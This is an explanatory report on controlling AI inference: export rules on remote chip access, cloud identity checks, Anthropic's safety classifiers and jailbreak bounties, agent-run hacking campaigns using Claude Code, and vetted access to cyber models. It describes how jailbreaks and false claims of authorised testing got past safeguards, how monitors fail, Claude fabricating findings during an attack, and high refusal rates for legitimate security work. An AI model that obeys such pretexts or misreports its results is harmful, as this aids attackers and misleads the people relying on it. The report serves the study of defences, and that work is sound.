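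Congress focused on Chinese companies' use of rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, had decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. It repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote use of American technology if that use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains.

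The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (Caixin, *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026). It was still going through Congress at the end of July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy supported the aim but thought the Senate version defined cloud infrastructure too narrowly (IAPS, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*). In June two members of the House introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

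BIS meanwhile used its existing power over chip exports. In January 2026 it began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, as it had before. Exporters had to meet several conditions, including customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

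A broader rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It covers data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. A company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to such a data centre. Data centres already providing that much computing power to these companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January and could still change the rule.

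"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. One Nvidia H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 of these chips, counted across data centres that work as one system. The operator has to know where each large customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so the rule amounts to a single-purpose KYC check.

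The rule targets arrangements like the one described in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026), in which Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. By contrast, chips that stay in a data centre inside the United States are not exports. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in December that, under both Biden and Trump, Commerce had allowed Chinese companies to use Nvidia hardware on American soil.

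Of these measures, only the January and November chip rules are in force. Neither requires a US cloud company to identify an ordinary customer, and neither depends on what the customer does with the chips.

### Objections and replies

Privacy was the most common concern outside the United States. A group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the US plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Egan and Heim argued that their own scheme needed only identity documents and billing data that providers already had. That argument applies less well to the Commerce proposal, which also covered information about the model and the customer's security. Allison and Triolo expected cloud companies to rely on customers to report much of this information, and it was unclear how the companies would verify it.

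KYC is expensive in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. They expected the cost for cloud computing to be low because the scheme would cover few customers and mostly very large providers, but that depends on setting a high threshold. Checking every foreign account, as Commerce proposed, would cost more and affect many people who pose no risk. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) points out that export controls on remote access would also disrupt compliance systems that cloud companies have built over nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export.

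Allied governments might also object to the United States being able to order a cloud company to cut off one of their citizens or businesses. Allison and Triolo noted the backlash in France against a 2018 US law that helped American courts obtain data from overseas servers. They suggested that developers report large training runs to their own governments, which could share selected information. Cloud companies would only confirm that the developers had reported. This would reduce the sensitive data going to Washington, but it would take long negotiations, and Allison and Triolo thought the arrangement would eventually have to include China.

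Customers who dislike the checks can also move to a foreign cloud. In 2024 three US companies had about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure, but Alibaba and Huawei were competing with them in some countries. Egan and Heim accepted that a purely American scheme would push some customers away and become less effective over time. They proposed international standards, backed as a last resort by the threat of withholding US chips. They also wanted to deny large amounts of computing only to organisations on the Entity List, so that most foreign customers would have little reason to leave.

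The November 2026 rule makes moving less useful to large Chinese companies because it applies to controlled chips in data centres around the world. It does much less about an individual attacker, who needs far less hardware and can move to a small hosting company.

### Why rules for training miss inference

Training a model with a trillion parameters takes thousands of chips, but a person who has the weights can run it on one rented server. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 140 gigabytes for the text the model is processing.

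At the speed assumed earlier, that server would have to run constantly for about 1,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, so Egan and Heim's check would never apply to a customer who used it to run agents. The November rule counts capacity instead of accumulated operations, but even it allows a great deal of inference. Its limit of about 760 chips would be enough for 95 of these servers, each running its own copy of the model and able to serve many agents at once.

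Egan and Heim knew their scheme would miss dangerous uses of smaller amounts of computing. They thought lowering the threshold to catch these uses would produce too much information and burden the industry, and that other safeguards should deal with them. They also suggested a tiered system, with light identity checks for all cloud customers and a full investigation of those above the threshold. The light checks could help identify who rented a server used in an attack, unless the renter had used someone else's identity.

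Laws that directly regulate AI models have the same gap. Ansari compared thresholds in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none placed duties on inference. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold can also miss capable models, because developers can make up for less training by using more computing when the model answers. For example, a model can produce many answers and keep the best, or reason for longer before replying. Ansari suggests that these methods might cut the training needed for an ability from 10^26 operations to 10^24, though this is an illustration, not a measurement.

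Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for finding models that deserve closer attention. But a check designed for a few large customers is hard to apply to inference, where programs send huge numbers of small requests. Ansari also expects privacy to be a greater obstacle, since monitoring individual requests exposes more about a customer than recording the size of a training run.

### Ansari's survey of inference controls

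In September 2026 Ansari published a taxonomy of twenty mechanisms for governing inference, sorted into monitoring, verification and enforcement. One verification mechanism is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Ansari rated each mechanism's readiness on a four-point scale, using research papers and the documentation of four commercial providers.

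| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1. Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially |
| 2. Near-term | The technology exists but needs about two to three years of integration or scaling up |
| 3. Requires research | Important parts are missing and may take about five to ten years |
| 4. Speculative | The idea exists only in academic work |

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms had technology in commercial use. A rating of 1 means only that a provider uses the technology for some purpose, not that it would satisfy a regulator or withstand an attacker. For example, a company's billing limits may show that rate limiting works technically without showing that it stops misuse.

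Agents pose a further problem because the customer's program normally sets their tool permissions. A model provider that wanted to let an agent search the web but not use a command line would usually have to rely on that program to enforce the restriction.

Ansari then considered who might try to defeat each mechanism, distinguishing three levels of capability and four roles: the developer, the deployer who runs the AI model or builds it into a product, the end user, and someone who fine-tunes the model or builds an agent around it. The readiness ratings held only when the deployer cooperated and the user had low or medium capability. Fine-tuning could remove safeguards inside a model, although controls on the platform around it might survive.

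No mechanism was adequate against a highly capable state deploying a model itself. Most inference controls depend on the deployer to keep honest logs, run the approved model and apply the filters. A government that runs a model in its own data centre can ignore these requirements, and one that rents servers through a front company can give the compute provider false information.

The readiness ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater independently scored seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two, both verification mechanisms, which the second rater considered less ready. Ansari reports a weighted kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The weighting treats a one-point disagreement as far less serious than a three-point one, and without it kappa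 falls to 0.53. With only seven mechanisms, one more disagreement could have changed either figure considerably, so the count of fifteen should be treated as approximate. The finding about states depends less on the exact scores, because it follows mainly from who controls the computers.

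## 2025: classifiers, account checks and the first attacks run largely by agents

No law required model providers to control inference, so their controls in 2025 were voluntary. That year Anthropic began screening requests to its strongest model for help with biological weapons, and both Anthropic and OpenAI began looking more closely at who their customers were. Anthropic also described two hacking campaigns carried out mostly by its coding agent, Claude Code. These were among the first public cases to show how well a provider's controls worked against an attacker who delegated most of an attack to an agent.

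### How a safety classifier works

Providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model past this training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested safety classifiers at Anthropic as a second line of defence, checking both prompts and replies. They concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work for nearly every question in a field such as chemical weapons. An untrained person who wants to make such a weapon needs detailed answers to many questions and can't tell which answers are wrong, so a jailbreak that works only once or twice is not much help.

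The training data starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explaining the properties of household chemicals but not how to obtain restricted ones. A model without safety training then writes both allowed and forbidden questions, along with answers. The researchers expand this set by translating and rewording the examples and combining them with known jailbreaks, and they have a model invent new attacks. They also add many harmless conversations so that the classifier doesn't learn to flag every mention of chemistry. If a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new data.

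Anthropic trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier reads the whole prompt. Users see the reply as the main model writes it, so after each token (a word or part of one), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful.

Each classifier has a threshold, the score at which the system acts. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. For example, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats.

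When a score crosses the threshold, Anthropic's system blocks the exchange, even in the middle of a reply. A provider could instead warn the user, save the exchange for a human reviewer, or pass the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with its Fable 5 model in June 2026.

### Paying people to break it

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. The attackers spent an estimated 3,200 to 7,400 hours and submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. One report had seemed to, but only because a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after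 the output classifier had flagged the response.

This prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers then built a more lenient system from smaller models, limited to chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95% of a set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. The second system raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues did not have people attack it, so their paper does not show that a filter lenient enough for a product can resist determined people, as the prototype did.

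A public challenge soon produced successful attacks. Participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that four of the 339 people who got past the first question completed all eight, taking at least 33 hours each and about 50 on average. In *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for finding security flaws, gives 339 as the total number of participants, so the success rate is a little unclear. HackerOne also says that only one of the four winning teams had a universal jailbreak. A second team came close, and the other two used different tricks for different questions.

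Fifty hours is an obstacle to someone acting on impulse, but not to a funded group. The jailbreaks also made the answers somewhat worse. On one question, the winning answers averaged 6.0 points for detail, compared with 9.6 for an unguarded model. Part of that gap is probably because the challenge let participants move on as soon as they reached the pass mark.

### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic began using such classifiers in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). This tier of Anthropic's safety policy is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use CBRN weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was that capable, though it had not established that it was. It also wanted practice with the safeguards before it was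 certain to need them. ASL-3 also required better protection of the model's weights against theft.

At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Before the release, Anthropic disguised 25 harmful biology questions in a range of ways, making about 10,000 attempts in all, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. They also blocked everything from an internal trial in which people had planned a biological attack with a model's help. On two public sets of biology questions they blocked 65% and 72%. Both sets exclude the most dangerous questions, so the lower rates are not necessarily failures.

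Anthropic assumed that people would still find jailbreaks, so it added ways to find and fix them. Slower monitoring programs examine conversations afterwards. They can use more computing power than a classifier that has to run while the reply is being written, but they can't stop it. The company pays up to $26,000 for a report of a universal jailbreak and hires firms to watch criminal markets for jailbreaks and stolen API keys.

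To fix a gap in a classifier, Anthropic has a model write many variations on the new jailbreak and retrains the classifier on them. In a test on about 16,000 prompts from the earlier bounty programme, training on variations of the first half cut the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took an hour or two, though deploying it could take days. Retraining also raised the false alarm rate on advanced but legitimate biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that more harmless training examples could lower this rate. It also exempts some organisations from the classifiers after checking their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules.

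With all this in place, Anthropic expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It considered this good enough because it believed an untrained person would need weeks or months of repeated questions to make a weapon. The safeguards give less protection if a short conversation is enough. Anthropic's announcement also said the new deployment measures were not meant to address misuse unrelated to CBRN weapons, which left out hacking.

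### A cheaper classifier

Further testing at Anthropic turned up jailbreaks in which neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful by itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how two of the newer attacks affected the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a set of hard science questions, but only 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. Evasion therefore leaves the attacker with a much less capable model, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that weakens the model less.

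Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input and output classifiers with an "exchange" classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt. The exchange classifier was harder to fool but cost about 50% more to run. They then split the work into two stages. A cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier, which decides whether to refuse. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because innocent users usually don't notice when their exchanges go to the second.

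In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. It uses the activations, the internal numbers that the main model computes anyway as it writes. For each token it calculates

p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. For a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

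The labels used to train the probe marked only whole exchanges as harmful or harmless, but a harmful exchange may begin in exactly the same way as a harmless one. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for rating that shared beginning as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight to the places where the probe rated harm as most likely. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger it.

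The table compares the versions. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attempts by paid attackers | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
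| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is in cost. If the older system added about 24% to the cost of inference, as the lenient one of January 2025 did, the newest would add less than 1%. A provider could then afford to screen every step of every agent's work. The refusal rate fell from 0.073% for the older system in the paper's table to the 0.05% given in the abstract. The introduction compares 0.05% with 0.38% for the 2025 research system, which may make the improvement look larger.

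The gain in strength is less certain, because the attackers found so few jailbreaks. They spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak, which did not get answers to all eight questions. If that system were as weak as the two-stage version without a probe, the same number of attempts would turn up one jailbreak or none about 48% of the time. If it were as weak as the oldest system, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. Bounty programmes also measure only what people will do for the reward offered. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe, although they needed automated tools and much effort.

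### Why most alarms are false

When misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms, as with OpenAI's detector for GPT-2's text. Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. If its classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 95 malicious sessions and about 100,000 innocent ones, so roughly one flag in a thousand is correct. Reviewing each flag for five minutes would take more than 8,000 hours.

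Reducing false alarms would improve this ratio much more than catching the last five malicious sessions, which would hardly change it. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of innocent sessions, there would be about 5,000 false alarms, and one flag in 54 would be real. For half of all flags to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 innocent sessions.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the provider responds to an alarm. A classifier that only withholds a single reply can be worth having even if 999 in 1,000 of its alarms are false, when the danger is a biological weapon and innocent users can rephrase their questions. Closing accounts or calling the police on the same evidence would harm far too many innocent users.

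Providers therefore look for more evidence before taking serious action, beginning with the account's history. Suppose a second check of past activity keeps 90% of the malicious sessions that the classifier flagged and only 1% of the innocent ones. That leaves about 86 malicious sessions and 1,000 innocent ones, which people could review in about 90 hours. The second check helps only to the extent that it adds new information. A professional who tests clients' computer security will have a history full of hacking, so checking that history will repeat the classifier's mistake.

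Human reviewers can weigh context that a score leaves out, but someone they ban may come back under another name. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, from January 2024, is about how an AI company could manage dangerous uses if it could not make its models refuse reliably. Such a company can still try to catch a user before they finish the dangerous work, which is easier if identity checks let it link the user's accounts.

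### Asking who the customer is

When OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations in April 2025, it said that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules. Shortly before, it had announced that it would remove the accounts of users in China and North Korea whom it suspected of surveillance and influence operations, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). It already screened new accounts against sanctions lists. The new check required a person to present a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. An operator who wanted to open 20 verified accounts at once would therefore need IDs from 20 people.

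OpenAI did not require the check for basic access, but withheld its newest models and some features from those who did not take it. Users described the effect in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Without verification, smaller customers could not use the new o3 and o4-mini reasoning models through the API, while larger customers could use them but could not see summaries of their reasoning. A new image model also required verification.

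The thread shows some of the problems the check caused for honest users. Several people failed because of a blurry photograph or an expired link, could not try again, and got no answer from support. Others objected to giving a picture of their face to Persona, the outside company that carried out the checks. One solo developer began preparing to use other providers, partly for fear of losing access without explanation. People who post complaints on a forum are not a fair sample of customers, so the thread can't be used to estimate how often verification failed.

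Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that criminals can get around the check by taking over an account whose owner has already passed it. She thought someone had to monitor every exchange with the model for abnormal behaviour, and that OpenAI's customers could not leave this entirely to OpenAI. Fraudulent and stolen accounts later became a common way around such checks.

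OpenAI has since tightened the rules. By August 2026, its *API Organization Verification* allowed each person to verify only one account or organisation, and they could not verify another even after 90 days. For some products, OpenAI also verifies the business, sometimes by checking its legal name and documents against official registers. Applicants who fail verification keep their existing access.

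In September 2025 Anthropic barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region, wherever the organisation itself operates. Its terms already excluded customers in China and some other places, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, regardless of their leaders' preferences. Anthropic also feared that they would use its models to improve competing ones.

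The new rule went further than other American AI companies had gone, and an Anthropic executive put the cost in lost revenue at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The rule excludes companies because of what their owners could make them do, including many that have done nothing wrong. It is useful mainly against companies that buy openly under their own names, because a hacking group that signs up as a made-up customer doesn't report who owns it.

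### The extortion campaign of August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. The campaign affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency, as The Japan Times (2025) also reported.

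Claude took part in every stage. It searched for vulnerable systems, helped the attacker get into networks and collect passwords, and disguised malicious programs so that security software would miss them. It then sorted the stolen files, studied the victims' finances to suggest how much they could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". The attacker still chose the aim and gave Claude a file of standing instructions, which included preferred methods and falsely described the attacker as an authorised security tester working under contract.

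Anthropic's staff found the campaign by searching for threats themselves, not through an automatic alarm. The company banned the accounts but did not publish how long they had been active. It began developing a classifier for this kind of activity only after the discovery. The classifiers introduced in May looked for biological weapons, so the case did not test them. It does show that in mid-2025 an attacker could use a provider's agent for many break-ins without the provider's routine checks stopping them.

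Other cases in the same publication show how much the speed of detection varied. A Chinese group used Claude for nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese targets, and appears to have broken into major telecommunications companies and government databases. Anthropic found this group through a similar manual search. A Russian-speaking developer used Claude to write malware, and samples appeared on VirusTotal, a website for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code, so a ban a day later would have been too late to stop those programs.

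Anthropic acted fastest when it could recognise the customer. In October 2024 a North Korean group opened four accounts from network addresses that security researchers had already linked to it. An automatic check banned two of them before anyone had sent a prompt, and the group abandoned the other two. This is the clearest success in the publication, but the group went on to develop new malware and, according to outside researchers, infected more than 140 victims.

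### The espionage campaign of November 2025

Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a larger operation, which the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers tried to get into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told Claude they were a cybersecurity firm carrying out defensive tests, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the work by itself, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

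Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, investigated it for about ten days and banned accounts as it identified them. It did not say how long the group had already been active, so the ten days cover only the company's response. It also warned the affected organisations and shared its findings with the authorities. Afterwards it added new classifiers and began work on tools for earlier detection, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*.

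Few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. By Anthropic's account, Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which slowed them down.

Some security researchers doubted that the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic said. They also complained that the company had not published technical evidence, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that other defenders could have used to look for the same group. Without such evidence, outsiders cannot check the figure of 80 to 90%, and Anthropic has an interest in making its models appear powerful and its safety team effective. But the company is unlikely to have invented the story outright, because it was embarrassing to admit that attackers had used its product.

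The estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work would be hard to interpret even if everyone accepted it. A person who picks the target, judges whether a result is real and decides when to go further may take only a tenth of the actions, but those decisions determine what the model does. For a provider, though, the number of actions that go through the model matters more than who made the important decisions. If attackers leave that much of the work to Claude, Anthropic has a record of most of what they did, and when it closes their accounts they lose the model that was doing most of the work.

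Anthropic has continued to publish such cases. Its September 2026 report covers 37 groups with tracking numbers, according to a catalogue entry for Anthropic's reports. The longer list may reflect more misuse, better detection, or both.

### What a single request can't show

Attackers can split harmful work into innocent-looking requests or spread it over several companies' models, so a provider that judges each request separately may approve every step of an attack. An account's history may reveal work that was split up, but not work spread across companies. If one company's model finds a weak point and another's writes the program to exploit it, neither company has the full record unless they share information. In the extortion case, Anthropic shared technical details with partners, but only after it had found the campaign.

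Blocking only some requests is also more likely to stop an attempt to make a weapon than an attempt at hacking. Sharma and colleagues illustrated the value of their system with a process in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 0.6%. An untrained person making a chemical weapon can't easily tell which answers were incomplete. A hacking agent usually can, because it can run the code and see whether it works. It can then reword its request, so the block may only delay the attack.

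In both campaigns the attackers claimed to be testing security with permission. A professional tester's work is legal because the target system's owner has consented, but a provider can't confirm that consent from the text of a request. A classifier strict enough to stop the attackers would also stop many professionals, unless the provider had another way to tell them apart.

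## February to May 2026: the strongest cyber models go to vetted users

If a provider can't tell a professional tester from an attacker by their requests, it can vet the professional before the work starts. OpenAI began doing this in February 2026. In April Anthropic limited access to an unreleased model to about 50 organisations because it thought the model too dangerous for the public. Both companies hoped that defenders would fix software flaws before attackers had models as capable. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls Anthropic's version a "differential access program".

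### The case for a head start

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers did not intend, such as reading another user's files. An exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. A model that finds vulnerabilities helps attackers or defenders, whichever use it first. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) predicted that many such models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, so the company wanted defenders to have its best models first.

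For this to work, defenders have to act quickly. Suppose a model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and attackers get a similar model nine months later. If developers fix 100 flaws a month, 100 will still be open by then, compared with 820 if they fix only 20 a month. An update that fixes a flaw, called a patch, protects only those who install it, and attackers can study the patch to learn what the flaw was.

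The vetted group also has to be broad enough to include the people who maintain the software attackers would target. Access must not leak, because an attacker who gets the model early can use it while most of the flaws are still unpatched.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The company's classifiers for detecting suspicious hacking activity could also interrupt legitimate security work. Individuals who verified their identity through an automated check would meet fewer refusals. A few organisations could use more permissive models by invitation. In April, the company began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

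By May there were three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes.

| Level | What changes | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | Standard safeguards | General use, including ordinary programming |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Classifiers block less | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking that patches work |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | The model itself refuses less, and vetting and account controls are stricter | Authorised simulated attacks, such as penetration tests |

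Applicants might have to describe their organisation, its security skills, the work they planned and the account they would use. OpenAI considered their identity, the risks, the intended use and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A paid contract did not guarantee approval. Approved users could test only systems they owned or had permission to test, and they could not resell their access or build it into a product for their customers.

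A vetted account is also more useful to a thief than an ordinary one. From 1 June, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to turn on phishing-resistant login. Organisations could instead attest that their own login system resisted phishing.

OpenAI said that, even for approved users, it would block credential theft, malware deployment, attacks on other people's systems, and techniques for hiding in a network or keeping access to it.

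OpenAI illustrated the levels with two requests about a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. The user first asks for a working exploit with instructions. At the default level, the system blocks the request or offers something safer, such as a scanner for affected versions. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. The user then asks to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and suggests ways to check the user's own systems, while GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program to carry out the attack and tries it on the practice server.

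Neither request includes evidence that the website's owner has agreed, so at the highest level OpenAI relied on its vetting and the user's promise. A vetted firm's claim that it has permission is more believable than the same claim from the attackers in Anthropic's two 2025 cases, and OpenAI knows whom to hold responsible if the claim is false.

### More permissive, not much more capable

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test of hacking skill. The public therefore already had a model of about the same ability. Refusals and classifiers separated ordinary users from vetted ones, so a good jailbreak of the public model would give an attacker much of what the vetted users had. OpenAI relied on these safeguards to hold, a risk Anthropic chose not to take with Mythos Preview.

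Refusals also remained a problem for vetted users. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported an internal test of how often models complied with requests for advanced work, such as bypassing logins or chaining exploits. GPT-5.5-Cyber complied with 57.3% of the requests, so even the most trusted customers could expect many refusals. Its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, complied with 95.0%. OpenAI had also trained the newer model to do better at some specialised tasks, including finding unknown flaws.

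GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model at the time, complied with 1.5% of these requests under standard safeguards and 2.0% with the middle level of access. OpenAI had removed the classifiers for users at that level, but the model's training still made it refuse. Removing classifiers therefore does little for a penetration tester unless the provider also changes the model. The test focused on the riskiest requests, so it doesn't show how much the middle level helped with everyday defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading companies' models.

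### The terms by November

In August OpenAI renamed the middle and upper levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. It then tightened access as its models improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated the company's Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work.

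The table gives OpenAI's terms at the end of November.

| Model | Not approved | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
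| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

An organisation's approval takes effect only when an administrator enables it for particular people or projects and the user then switches it on for a request. This limits how much of the organisation's traffic runs with weaker safeguards. Individuals can apply for Blue but not Red, apart from a few existing exceptions. An independent researcher who has passed OpenAI's checks therefore gets the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as someone who has not.

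### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic had trained it as a general-purpose model and attributed its hacking ability to its skill at programming and reasoning. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that such models could now find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic had not yet developed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and wanted to try new ones on a less capable Claude Opus model first.

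In the preceding weeks, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had fixed these flaws before the announcement.

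Project Glasswing gave the model to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

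On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. A week later, Anthropic released Mythos 5, a slightly stronger successor.

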